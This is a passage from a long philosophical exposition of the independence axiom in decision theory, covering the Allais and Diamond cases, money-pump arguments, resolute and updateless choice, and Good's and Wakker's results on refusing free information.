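In other work, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they add propositions about chances, such as "the chance that I get $100 is 0.5". An agent may care what the chance was even given that it got the $100, and a 50% chance of the money need not be half as desirable as the money itself. Such an agent can value an increase from a 99% to a 100% chance of $1 million more than an increase from 10% to 11%, and still maximise expected desirability. Unlike Pettigrew's pairs, a 50% chance of $100 can be part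 of many different options, so an agent's attitude towards it affects other choices. They need to explain why anyone who knows whether they have a prize should care what the chance of getting it was.

### An Allais choice for a charity

Suppose the four lotteries pay out to a charity, and nobody will ever learn the result because any winnings arrive anonymously among many other donations. The chooser still prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Regret and disappointment cannot explain this, because nobody will be able to feel them.

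It is hard to see whom giving up a guarantee harms if nobody knows about it, though a defender of redescription could say it is bad anyway. The charity's patients are no worse off if the help they miss was once certain than if it was once unlikely. The choice cost the charity $1 million, but on ticket 1 that is equally true of L2 and L4, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of "nothing". By Broome's rule, then, they are probably the same outcome, and the chooser breaks independence.

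Curved utility doesn't help much either. For a large charity, the fifth million may do about as much good as the first, in which case the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 5. The example agent then prefers L2, valued at 1.02, to L1, valued at 1. But an agent with r(p) = p³ still makes the Allais choices, valuing L2 at 0.974 against 1 for L1, and L4 at 0.005 against 0.0013 for L3. Rank-dependent utility can therefore account for the Allais choices without regret, as Buchak would expect, since on her view the value of the guarantee does not depend on feelings.

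But the case looks different from the patients' side. Suppose that $1 million would treat one group of 1,000 people, and $5 million would treat them and 4,000 others. Moving from L1 to L2 lowers each of the first group's chances of treatment from 100% to 99%, and moving from L3 to L4 lowers them from 11% to 10%. Both moves raise each of the others' chances from 0% to 10%. A chooser who takes L1 and L4 must think that the last percentage point before certainty is worth more than the others, or that it matters that somebody is certain to get help, over and above what it does for each patient. An agent in Bradley and Stefánsson's theory can hold the first view, and one in Buchak's can hold something like the second. Neither view is inconsistent, but both are harder to defend to the 4,000 without appealing to regret.

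### When a coin flip is fairer

The economist Peter Diamond posed a different challenge to independence. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need and equal claims. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either. Expected utility theory can't represent this preference if the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", because the coin toss's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities and can't exceed both.

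Bradley and Stefánsson point out against Buchak that rank-dependent utility doesn't allow a lottery to be better than its best prize either, because her weights also produce an average of the prizes' values. In their view, their own theory has the advantage of handling the Allais and Diamond preferences in the same way, by letting the value of an outcome depend on what might have been.

Scott Garrabrant's "geometric rationality" does allow it. In its simplest form, the rule takes the geometric mean of people's expected utilities. If each patient's utility is 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, giving it to Ann scores √(1 × 0) = 0, and so does giving it to Bob. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The rule violates independence, since a mixture of two options with equal scores can score higher than either.

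The rule can violate stochastic dominance if outcomes include nothing about how the hospital chose. Suppose that Bob would get a small consolation, worth 0.04, if Ann had the kidney. Giving the kidney to Ann now scores 0.2 and giving it to Bob still scores 0, but the coin toss scores about 0.51. The rule ranks the toss above giving Ann the kidney for sure, although the toss can only lead to that result or to one the rule scores lower.

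Redescribing the outcomes seems much more natural here than in the Allais problem. "Bob dies after losing a fair draw" differs from "Bob dies because the hospital passed him over", and it is plainly reasonable to prefer the first. Broome's rule therefore allows them to count as separate outcomes, so the preference for a draw does not violate independence. The distinction also passes the test that regret failed, because passing Bob over without a draw would still have been unfair to him even if nobody ever learned how the hospital chose.

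## Money pumps and choice over time

An agent that weights probabilities can accept that winning nothing has the same value however it happens, and still care about the lottery as a whole. Arguments about separate outcomes are meant to show that this makes no sense, but they don't show that it harms the agent. Arguments about choice over time are meant to show that it does. When an agent makes several choices in a row, some of the uncertainty is resolved between them, and the plan that looked best at the start may no longer look best. Someone who knows the agent's preferences may then be able to charge it money to switch plans.

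### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 Peter Hammond derived independence from two conditions on how an agent acts over time. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), which argues against the axiom, gives them in roughly this form:

- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plan that it ranked best in advance. Whenever it reaches a choice, it does what that plan prescribes.
- Consequentialism: at each choice, the agent's decision depends only on what can still happen from that point on. It chooses as it would if the rest of the problem were all there had ever been. (This has nothing to do with the ethical theory of the same name.)

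Both conditions have to hold in every possible sequence of choices. To see how they lead to independence, take any lotteries A, B and C. With probability p, the agent gets to choose between A and B. Otherwise it gets C.

1. Suppose that the agent prefers A to B. If it reaches the choice, C is out of the question, so by consequentialism it picks A.
2. By dynamic consistency, this is what its best plan prescribed. So the plan of picking A, which amounts to {A, p; C, 1 − p}, cannot be worse than the plan of picking B, which amounts to {B, p; C, 1 − p}.
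3. The same holds for any C, so mixing both lotteries with C at the same probability never reverses the agent's preference.

Anyone who violates independence must therefore give up one of the two conditions. Money pumps are an attempt to show that doing so is a mistake, which Hammond's theorem doesn't show.

### A pump for the example agent

Suppose the example agent, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, holds a sure $1 million. A trader will draw one of the hundred Allais tickets. If the ticket is one of the first eleven, the trader will offer to swap the $1 million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The agent can pay a small fee now to prevent the trader from ever making this offer. The agent knows all of this from the start.

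The agent gets L1, worth 1, if it never swaps and L2, worth 0.9901, if it swaps whenever it can, so beforehand it prefers not to swap. But once one of the first eleven tickets has come up, it will swap, because $1 million is worth 1 to it and the gamble is worth 1.65. Foreseeing this, it values waiting at 0.9901 and will pay any fee that lowers its utility by less than 0.0099. (If utility were linear between $0 and $1 million, that would be up to $9,900.) Whichever ticket comes up, it ends up with $1 million minus the fee, although it could have kept the whole $1 million by turning down both offers.

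An expected utility maximiser has no reason to pay. With the same utilities, it values L2 at 1.09 and the chance of $5 million at 1.82, so it wants to swap both before and after the draw. If $5 million were worth only 1.05 to it, it would want to keep the $1 million at both times.

The agent in the example pays because it predicts its own later choice, which not every agent does. Edward McClennen's 1990 book made the distinction between naive, sophisticated and resolute agents standard.

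| Agent | How it chooses | What it does here | What it gets, valued at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | At each point, starts on the plan that looks best, without asking whether it will stick to it | Refuses to pay, meaning to keep the $1 million, then swaps if it can | L2, worth 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and does the best it can given those predictions | Pays the fee | $1 million minus the fee, worth between 0.9901 and 1 |
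| Resolute | Adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out | Refuses to pay, then refuses the swap | L1, worth 1 |

The naive agent pays nothing here, but a trader can pump it if it starts with L2. The trader offers to exchange L2 for L1 for a fee that lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.004. The naive agent accepts, because L1 minus the fee is worth 0.996. If one of the first eleven tickets comes up, the trader offers the 10-in-11 chance of $5 million back for a second fee, and the agent accepts again. On those tickets it has paid two fees to get back what it started with, and on the others it has paid one fee and gained nothing. A sophisticated agent that violates independence avoids this pump because it foresees the second trade and refuses the first, but its foresight exposes it to a different pump.

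### A pump against the Allais choices themselves

The first pump exploits the example agent's preference for the 10-in-11 chance over a sure $1 million, which Allais choosers need not have. Savage preferred the sure money. If he had also kept his preference for L4, a trader could have given him L4, announced that he could take the sure money instead if one of the first eleven tickets was drawn, and then charged him to withdraw that offer. But neither pump works on an Allais chooser who is exactly indifferent between the sure money and the chance.

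Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, adapted a 1960s argument by Howard Raiffa that covers all Allais choosers. *Money-Pump Arguments* develops it into what Gustafsson calls the Constant-Outcomes money pump. The agent starts with a package that gives L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, the agent may pay one fee to make the trader leave. Otherwise, after the toss, the trader offers to replace L3 with L4 on heads, or L2 with L1 on tails, for two fees. Allais choosers prefer the replacement lottery in each case.

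If the fees are small enough, an Allais chooser will accept either trade after the toss. So before the toss, these are the possibilities that matter:

| What the agent does | Heads | Tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every offer | L3 | L2 | 5% $5M, 50% $1M, 45% nothing |
| Pays before the toss | L3 minus one fee | L2 minus one fee | The same, minus one fee |
| Waits and then trades | L4 minus two fees | L1 minus two fees | The same, minus two fees |

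The prizes and their chances are identical in all three rows. Since the agent knows it will trade if it waits, it pays one fee now to avoid paying two later, even though it could have paid none.

Suppose each fee lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.003. After the toss, the example agent prefers L4 minus two fees to L3 (0.014 against 0.0121) and L1 minus two fees to L2 (0.994 against 0.9901). Before the toss, it values the three rows at 0.305, 0.302 and 0.299. It would choose the first row if it could trust itself to refuse the trades, but it can't, so it chooses the second.

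The same pump works on Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the package is a bet on "red or yellow" if the coin lands heads and a bet on black if it lands tails. Whatever the colour of the ball, the package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so it has an even chance of winning. A second package, with "black or yellow" on heads and red on tails, also has an even chance. Yet most people would pay to move from the first package to the second, one bet at a time.

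The pump does not assume that the agent is neutral about risk. To show that the agent would rather pay one fee than two, Gustafsson needs only a very weak form of dominance, on which a lottery is worse if each of its outcomes is an equally likely outcome of the other with some money taken away. Buchak accepts full stochastic dominance, which is stronger, and neither of the Allais preferences violates it. The pump also does without completeness and transitivity. These are all its assumptions:

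| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unidimensional continuity of preference | An agent that prefers X to Y would still prefer X with some small certain loss attached |
| Weak equiprobable dominance | An agent prefers a lottery to one with the same outcomes and chances but a certain loss attached to every outcome |
| Backward induction | An agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least for choices it can reach without having made an irrational one |
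| Unexploitability | An agent that knows the whole series of offers does not pay for something it could keep by refusing them all |
| Decision-tree separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from it |
| Possibility | The situation in the pump could arise |
| Preferential invulnerability | If some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation |

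Backward induction is often controversial because it requires agents to trust their future rationality even after they have made an irrational choice. This pump avoids the problem. If refusing the first offer were rational, the agent would reach the toss without having made a mistake, accept the next trade and end up two fees poorer. Paying one fee is better, so refusing is not rational. The agent therefore pays at once, which ends the series.

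Gustafsson's 2020 version has only four assumptions. It keeps continuity, dominance and invulnerability, and replaces the rest with "prospect guidance", the principle that an agent never follows a plan at any point it could reach if it prefers another plan available there. An Allais chooser that makes both trades breaks this principle at the start, and one that refuses either trade breaks it after the toss. The shorter list isn't really weaker, because prospect guidance repeats Hammond's two conditions. It requires the agent to judge the whole lottery in advance and only the remainder later, and it requires the two judgements to agree.

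Even if all the assumptions are true, the pump doesn't establish the whole independence axiom. It rules out preferences that reverse when a common component is added, but not preferences that disappear. Gustafsson illustrates this with an invented theory in which some outcomes are good, some are neutral, and some "cancel" good ones. A lottery's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that is negative. An agent who follows this theory prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but is indifferent between them once each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome. The agent never reverses a preference, but doesn't maximise expected utility either. To rule out such agents, Gustafsson has to add completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle.

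The assumption that most critics reject is separability, which is essentially Hammond's consequentialism.

### Whether past risks still matter

In 1989 Mark Machina argued that an agent who violates independence should not evaluate the rest of a lottery as if it were a new choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* recounts his example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing one herself. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother gives her the treat because Benjamin has already had his chance. If the mother considered only what was still possible, she would face the same choice as before and want to toss again.

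An agent that follows Machina takes into account the risks it has already run. When the trader offers the swap, the agent still sees a choice between L1 and L2, so it refuses. It doesn't have to force itself to refuse, because it prefers the $1 million at that moment. No money pump works against this agent, and it keeps its Allais preferences.

Gustafsson answers with Broome's rule, on which getting the treat after a fair draw is a different outcome from getting it without one. The mother's preferences then depend only on what can still happen. This seems right about the mother, but it leaves open whether tickets that weren't drawn also make a difference to the outcome.

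The agent seems to have no good reason to keep counting tickets that are no longer in play. After the draw, the swap gains one unit of utility on ten of the eleven remaining tickets and loses one unit on the other. An agent that starts afresh gives the ten winning tickets a combined weight of 0.83 and the losing ticket 0.17. An agent that follows Machina uses the weights from L2, which are 0.01 for the ten tickets together and 0.0199 for the losing one. It therefore treats one ticket as about twice as important as ten equally likely ones, because of 89 tickets that have been ruled out and would have paid $1 million whether or not it swapped. Ignoring those tickets gives nobody grounds for complaint, whereas Benjamin could complain if his mother ignored the first toss.

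### Resolute choice

McClennen's resolute agent also refuses the swap, because it adopted a plan to refuse. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of what this could mean and rejects all of them.

On the simplest account, the agent prefers the swap when it is offered but refuses it anyway. Gustafsson calls this irrational, because the agent's preferences already include everything it cares about. One defence is that the plan was worth adopting, and an agent can benefit from such plans only if it carries them out. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason at the start, when the alternative was to face the offers without a plan. At the time of the swap, the alternative is a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which the agent prefers to what it has.

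This objection depends on what a preference is. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank options in one's mind, so an agent can choose against it. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, an agent that always keeps to its plan has no preference for the swap at that point, and the objection doesn't apply. In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, one reader asked what it could mean for a resolute agent to prefer the option it turns down. Another answered that the agent would take that option in a one-off choice. This is a good answer, but the resolute agent can reply that preferences about one-off choices needn't govern choices that belong to a larger plan.

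On another account, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants to swap. Gustafsson says that this avoids exploitation but that the money-pump argument still succeeds, because if an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid exploitation, there was something wrong with them. The original problem also did not include the option of changing one's preferences, and a trader could make that option expensive.

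The Constant-Outcomes pump shows that the example agent has to change more than it might claim, even though it still prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. With the fees above, its best plan is to refuse the first offer, keep L3 on heads and trade for L1 on tails, which is worth 0.306 before the toss. Expected utility allows the pair L1 and L3. If the fees are small enough, the best plan for any agent with a strictly convex r will also use a pair that expected utility allows. This is because choosing L1 on tails and L4 on heads amounts to an even mixture of two other plans, one with L1 and L3 and one with L2 and L4, and an agent that dislikes mixtures will prefer one of those plans. A resolute agent of this sort therefore escapes the pump, but it makes the Allais choices only when it faces them separately.

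A third way to be resolute is to become unable to deviate. Gustafsson objects that forming an intention does not normally remove an ability, and that binding oneself is again an additional option. Odysseus, for example, could choose whether to sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied. The trader in the first pump is in effect selling the option to bind oneself.

An agent might also care about keeping to its plans, and so prefer "$1 million, having kept to the plan" to a chance of $5 million with a broken plan. McClennen at one time described this as a second-order preference for steadfastness, but Gustafsson points out that anything the agent cares about belongs in its ordinary preferences. He also questions why the agent should care about keeping to its plans. Having adopted a plan gives it no new reason to follow the plan, and its original reasons for adopting it have lapsed. Wanting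 to avoid being pumped gives it no reason either, because by the time of the later offer the chance to come out ahead has gone, and minding about that is like minding about a sunk cost.

Part of this argument does not apply to independence. Gustafsson tests resolute choice mainly on an agent with circular preferences. He observes that when such an agent made its plan, it already preferred, leaving the plan itself aside, that it would later deviate. The example agent, however, ranks L1 above L2 at the start, so it wants its later self to refuse the swap if the time comes. By swapping, the later self would override an earlier preference about that choice. This doesn't prove that the later self should defer to that preference, but it gives the plan more authority than it would have if the agent had never wanted to take the plan's last step.

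The remaining account is a modest one, on which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers not to. This helps agents that cannot compare some of their options, but not the example agent, which definitely prefers to swap.

### Paying for protection against oneself

Buchak has defended sophisticated choice for agents that weight probabilities. The agent in the example cannot choose at the start to keep the $1 million whatever happens, because it cannot at that point make itself refuse the swap later. Paying the fee is the best of the options it does have. People often take similar precautions, such as leaving their credit cards at home before going to a casino.

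*Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that the payment is rational. Gustafsson objects to the agent's preferences, which are the only reason the free option is out of reach. The comparison with the casino supports him here more than it supports Buchak. Someone who leaves the cards at home regards the later urge to gamble as a lapse. The agent in the example can't regard wanting the swap that way, because its own theory of rational choice endorses both making the swap and paying to avoid it.

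It is less clear that the loss itself is a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson describes a series of offers in which an agent's winnings grow each time it accepts, but it loses them all, and a little more, if it never stops accepting. Any agent that likes money must stop somewhere and forgo a larger sum it could have had for certain. He concludes that forgoing a sure gain is not irrational in itself, but paying for something one could have kept for free is.

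The online essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* raises a doubt that makes this distinction hard to maintain. The same tree of choices and results can describe either case, depending on what the agent has at the start. Suppose that the example agent begins with $1 million minus the fee. A trader offers it the missing money as a gift, on condition that the trader may propose the swap if one of the first eleven tickets comes up. The agent turns down the gift. It faces the same results as before and makes the same choice, but now it has only forgone a gain. Gustafsson can answer that one possible situation in which the agent pays is enough to condemn its preferences. But if nothing is wrong with refusing the gift, it is odd that everything should depend on who held the fee first. (Agents like this will also refuse free information, for a similar reason.)

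The loss in these pumps is also small. The example agent pays less than 0.0099, and only once. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* proposed a way to take everything a sophisticated agent has. The trader sells the agent an incentive that will make its later self follow its plan, then announces a counter-incentive, then sells a remedy for that, and so on. Another commenter pointed out that this works only because the agent keeps failing to expect the next announcement, and that an expected utility maximiser with the same false beliefs would lose its money by betting on them. This scheme is not a money pump by Gustafsson's definition, because the agent doesn't know the series of trades in advance.

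People also don't seem to keep losing money in this way, according to evidence that Gustafsson cites. He thinks this doesn't harm his argument, because people who notice the pattern and change their preferences have learned the argument's lesson. One participant in the forum discussion asked whether AI agents that obey independence would come to control more resources than others in a free market. Someone replied that the answer depends on the measure. If we count expected resources, agents that maximise expected resources will do well, and agents that follow another rule will do well by their own measure. The same could be true of a process such as training.

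### The dispute over dropping the axiom

*On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before finding that geometry could be consistent without it. The essay's main logical point is that Hammond's conditions together imply independence, but an agent can avoid exploitation without meeting both, by giving up consequentialism and still carrying out its plans.

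In the comments, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to the essay's claim that sophisticated agents are also safe from money pumps. On the usual definition they aren't, as the first pump shows, and the author added a correction. Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma, that a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or changes them. The author replied that some agents do neither because they care about the whole course of events, like an investor who wants the highest long-run growth rate (the idea behind ergodicity economics). Such an agent prefers at every step to carry out the strategy that is best overall.

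Another commenter replied that this describes expected utility maximisers equally well, since they also stick to their original plans. To show that an agent has given up consequentialism, one needs a case in which following the best original plan leads to a different choice from evaluating only the remaining possibilities afresh. The agent in the example faces such a case, and there the author's answer amounts to Machina's. The agent's present preference takes account of tickets that can no longer come up, and we still need a reason why it should.

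Several people in the discussion looked for a reason to keep to a plan in cases where others can predict what an agent will do. In a story of Derek Parfit's, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to the city only if he is going to pay on arrival. Once he is in the city, paying gets him nothing. A traveller who considers only what is still possible will not pay, and a driver who can tell will leave him behind. Such a traveller would want to become someone who keeps to plans. This is a serious objection to separability as a general principle, but it has nothing to do with probability weighting, because an expected utility maximiser that decides afresh in the city would be left behind too. The story supports keeping to a plan when someone else's prediction of it makes a difference. In the first pump, however, the trader makes the same offers whatever the agent is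 disposed to do, and the agent loses money only because of its own forecast of what it will do.

### Choosing policies in advance

Updateless decision theory takes this reasoning furthest. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best before it observed anything, rather than choosing the best action given what it has observed. A policy here is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. In the first pump, the example agent's best policy is to refuse both offers, so an updateless version of it keeps the $1 million. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* (2026), a sequel to *On The Independence Axiom*, distinguishes this from resolute choice. A resolute agent follows a plan it made earlier, whereas an updateless agent does what the best plan would have prescribed, even if it never made one.

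The updateless theory partly grew out of doubts about independence. In the 2026 discussion, Wei Dai recalled arguing in 2009 that the axiom fails when an agent is uncertain about its own place in the world. Suppose that two exact copies of an agent are in separate rooms, and neither knows which room it is in. "I am in the first room" and "I am in the second" look like two outcomes of a lottery, but both copies exist. What one receives can complement or spoil what the other receives, so the usual reason for independence, that only one outcome will happen, does not apply. Vladimir Nesov extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty, and Dai published the theory two months later.

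According to *On Money-Pump Arguments*, this refutes all the pumps, because they assume separability and an updateless agent rejects it. This is logically correct, but a commenter in the 2026 dispute objected that updateless agents don't violate independence in the sense that matters. Their single actions may violate it, but they still maximise expected utility when they compare policies. Dai's own theory did so, though he called expected utility "a temporary placeholder" for the case of uncertainty about mathematics.

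The objection holds for that version of the theory, but it doesn't settle whether policies should be ranked by expected utility. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* treats the standpoint from which an agent evaluates its policies as separate from the rule it uses to score them. An updateless agent can weight the probabilities its policy gives to outcomes, just as the example agent weights those of a lottery. An agent that carries out its best policy can't lose money to its own later choices, however it ranks policies. Updatelessness therefore removes one argument against probability weighting, but doesn't otherwise support it.

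Defenders of independence then need an argument about policies themselves. Benja Fallenstein gave one in 2012, imagining an adviser that chooses a complete plan once and for all. Fallenstein argued that if one result of an experiment would make one plan look better than another, and the other result would make it look no worse, it should look better before the experiment is run. This is close to Savage's informal principle, which the example agent violates by preferring L1 to L2. The dispute therefore returns to whether each case contributes to a plan's value independently of the others, which money-pump arguments cannot settle.

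Brian Weatherson reaches a similar conclusion without a money pump. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* reports his Single Choice Principle, which covers problems in which the agent makes only one real choice. Under it, if it is rational to decide in advance to do something if a certain point arrives, it must be rational to do it when that point arrives. Weatherson argues that this principle forces Buchak's r to be the ordinary r(p) = p. He grants that violating it leads only to what he considers an inconsistency, not to a sure loss. The sequel denies the inconsistency, because the earlier question is about a whole gamble and the later one is about part of it. This reply is consistent, but it requires the agent to specify which whole gamble counts.

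One commenter objected that resolute choice needs a special moment at which the agent fixes its strategy. The choice of moment makes no difference to expected utility maximisers in ordinary gambles like these, but it does to agents that weight probabilities. Suppose the example agent has its $1 million because a coin it tossed last year landed tails, and heads would have given it $5 million outright. Refusing the swap is the better policy when judged just before the ticket draw, by 1 to 0.9901, but accepting is better when judged before the coin toss, by 1.29 to 1.25. If the agent judges its policies from the earlier standpoint, whether it swaps today therefore depends on a toss it lost a year ago, and may also depend on any even earlier gamble.

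## Refusing free information

In the first money pump, the example agent pays to avoid a choice it would face after learning something about the ticket. Even without the trader and the fee, the agent would rather choose before it learns anything. Many people think this alone counts against probability weighting, since it is hard to see how free information could be worth refusing.

### Good's theorem

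The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse it. Suppose an agent must choose one act from a menu and may first make a free observation. Write P(s, e) for the probability that the state of the world is s and the observation gives result e, and u(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s. The agent's two options have these values:

- Choosing now: maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e)u(a, s)
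- Looking first: Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e)u(a, s)

The formulas differ only in the position of the maximum. An agent that chooses now needs one act for all results, while an agent that looks can pick a different act for each. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let a* be the act that is best now.
2. Whatever the result, a* is still on the menu. So the act the agent picks after seeing the result is at least as good, given that result, as a*.
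3. Weight each result by its probability and add up. Looking is worth at least the expected utility of a*, which is the value of choosing now.

Looking is strictly better if some possible result would lead the agent to an act that it then prefers to a*.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with an even-money $1 bet on the racehorse Red Rum and a free tip. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and the horse has a 70% chance of winning if the tipster predicts a win and a 40% chance if he predicts a loss. Betting at once has an expected value of 10 cents. Listening first, and betting only if the tipster predicts a win, has an expected value of 20 cents. The tip may still lead the agent to bet on a losing horse, but on average its benefits outweigh this risk.

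The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility both before and after it looks.
- It updates by conditionalization, so its new probability for a state is its old probability for that state given the result. It also knows in advance that it will do this.
- Looking costs nothing in money, time, lost opportunities or anything else the agent cares about.
- Looking does not affect the states on which the success of the acts depends.
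- The possible results exclude each other, and the agent learns exactly which one is true.

The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the reason in the proof's presuppositions. Even the last assumption, which seems harmless, can fail. Ahmed and Salow adapt Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock with one hand that has sixty possible positions. An agent who glances at the clock can locate the hand only to within one position. The agent can buy a bet that the position is odd, a bet that it is even, or neither. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins.

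If the hand is at 53, the glance narrows its position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the agent buys the bet on even and loses. At every other position, the agent also buys the losing bet. Without looking, it would have bought neither bet, so even an expected utility maximiser should refuse to look. The possible results of the glance overlap, and the agent cannot tell exactly what it has learned. If it could, it would work out that the hand was at 53.

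The example works only if the glance leaves each neighbouring position with a probability above one quarter. Someone whose glance made the true position 80% likely would bet correctly. The example shows that a refusal to look need not come from probability weighting, though one may doubt that evidence ever works this way. Another exception arises with imprecise probabilities, where an agent has a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not extend to such agents under the plausible existing decision theories for them.

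### Wakker's converse

Good's theorem leaves open whether agents that violate independence also welcome free information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that they cannot always do so. Suppose an agent prefers lottery B to lottery A, but prefers {A, p; C, 1 − p} to {B, p; C, 1 − p}. Before it chooses between the two mixtures, it can find out whether it will get C.

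1. If it looks and learns that it will not get C, it picks B. If it learns that it will get C, it has nothing left to choose.
2. Looking therefore amounts to taking the mixture with B.
3. If the agent does not look, it takes the mixture with A, which it prefers.
4. So it refuses to look.

Some violations involve only indifference between A and B. The agent then has a reason to refuse free information only if the agent might break the tie in favour of B, which is a milder fault.

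Suppose the example agent has to choose between L1 and L2 and can first learn whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. As in the first money pump, the agent will give up the $1 million if it learns that the ticket is one of them. Looking is therefore worth 0.9901 to the agent now, and not looking is worth 1.

An expected utility maximiser can value looking by averaging the values of the positions it might end up in, weighted by their probabilities. With the same utilities, these positions are worth 1.82 (a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million) and 1 (a sure $1 million), so looking is worth 0.11 × 1.82 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.09. The example agent values looking at less than 1, even though it will end up in a position worth either 1.65 or 1.

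The agent doesn't mind the same information when it chooses between L3 and L4, because it prefers L4 both before and after learning it. Someone who shares Savage's taste for the outright gift, but still prefers L4 to L3, refuses the information in that choice instead.

The agent's attitude also depends on how much it can learn:

| What the agent can learn before choosing between L1 and L2 | What it does | Value now |
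|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Takes L1 | 1 |
| Whether the ticket is one of the first eleven | Takes L2 if it is | 0.9901 |
| Whether the ticket is number 1 | Takes L1 if it is, L2 otherwise | 1.01 |
| The exact number | Takes L1 on ticket 1, L2 on tickets 2–11 | 1.01 |

So the agent refuses only evidence that is strong enough to change its choice but too weak to rule out that the change will turn out badly.

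People also refuse information for other reasons, such as dread of bad news or a wish to avoid responsibility. Wakker would include these effects in the description of the outcomes, so that they don't count against independence. He conceded that this might look circular, since one could explain away any awkward case by finding a side effect of the information. He suggested that readers might therefore see his paper more as a proposal for how to set up decision theory than as a real defence of independence.

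He had a better answer to the objection that his argument assumes dynamic consistency. That assumption is nearly equivalent to independence, so relying on it would make the argument worthless. The argument only requires the agent to foresee that it would pick B after looking. The agent need not approve of that choice in advance, and it refuses to look because it doesn't approve.

### Evidence that misleads

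Buchak, who first defended refusing free information in 2010, argues that true information can lead to a worse choice. If ticket 1 comes up, the agent learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven. Its probability that the ticket pays $5 million under L2 rises from 10% to 91%, so it takes L2 and gets nothing. If any of the next ten tickets comes up instead, the same information leads the agent to take L2 and win an extra $4 million.

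An expected utility maximiser faces this danger too, but for such an agent the possible benefits always make up for it. The example agent gives the one bad ticket about twice as much weight as the ten good ones together, so from its present standpoint the information is, in Buchak's words, "not worth the risk". It can therefore refuse to look without fearing the truth or expecting to reason badly.

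In his review of *Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed stresses that the agent's view of the information will change *whatever* it learns. Suppose that L2 pays one dollar more than L1 on tickets 12 to 100. The example agent will then prefer L2 whether it learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven or that it isn't. Either way it will be glad that it looked, since otherwise it would have taken L1. But before looking it still prefers L1, and it refuses to look. Ahmed finds this irrational because he does not see how learning only whether the ticket is one of the first eleven could change the agent's mind about whether that fact was worth acting on. Buchak replies that the agent's preferences at each time are the right ones for that time, and that neither standpoint is better than the other.

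Buchak is right that the agent never holds contradictory preferences at a single moment. But people usually defer to someone who knows everything they know and more, as the agent's later self does. An agent who won't defer must think the later self leaves out something important. The later self leaves out only the tickets that can no longer come up, and anyone who thinks those tickets are irrelevant already has a reason to accept independence.

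Briggs (2015) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that violating the principle can also lead an agent to adopt a dominated strategy, one that does worse in every state than some available alternative. Paying the fee in the first money pump is an example. Buchak again replies that the better strategy is not really available. Ahmed answers that an act is available to an agent who would do it if they wanted to, and that only the later self's own preference stops it from taking L1.

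According to Buchak's reply, Briggs also objects that agents like this lose a useful way of simplifying decisions. An expected utility maximiser can work out the value of a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million once and use that value wherever the chance comes up. The example agent can't, because it prefers the chance over $1 million when comparing the two on their own but not when the chance is part of L2. Buchak maintains that such agents can still simplify their decisions in natural ways, though she grants that her critics have identified some drawbacks of her theory.

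### With and without the fee

If the agent can refuse to look without paying, it takes L1 and gets $1 million on every ticket, just as it would if it looked and kept to L1. The refusal is therefore not dominated, so Wakker's argument also needs the claim that refusing free information is irrational in itself.

In another respect, Wakker's argument is stronger than the money pump. Critics of money pumps say that nobody charges people to withhold information, and that we would avoid anyone who did. This objection doesn't apply to Wakker's argument, because free information is common. But both arguments assume that the agent foresees its later choices and makes them without regard to what is no longer possible. Anyone who rejects that assumption can reject both arguments.

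Ahmed and Salow doubt that a ban on refusing information is a neutral starting point. Inconclusive evidence can move an agent away from the truth, and people who disagree about risk may well disagree about whether to accept that danger. They propose a weaker principle, Conditionality: a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can freely do so. The agent can still choose the same act for every answer, so being able to do this only adds to its options. The principle requires a consistent ranking of acts but not independence.

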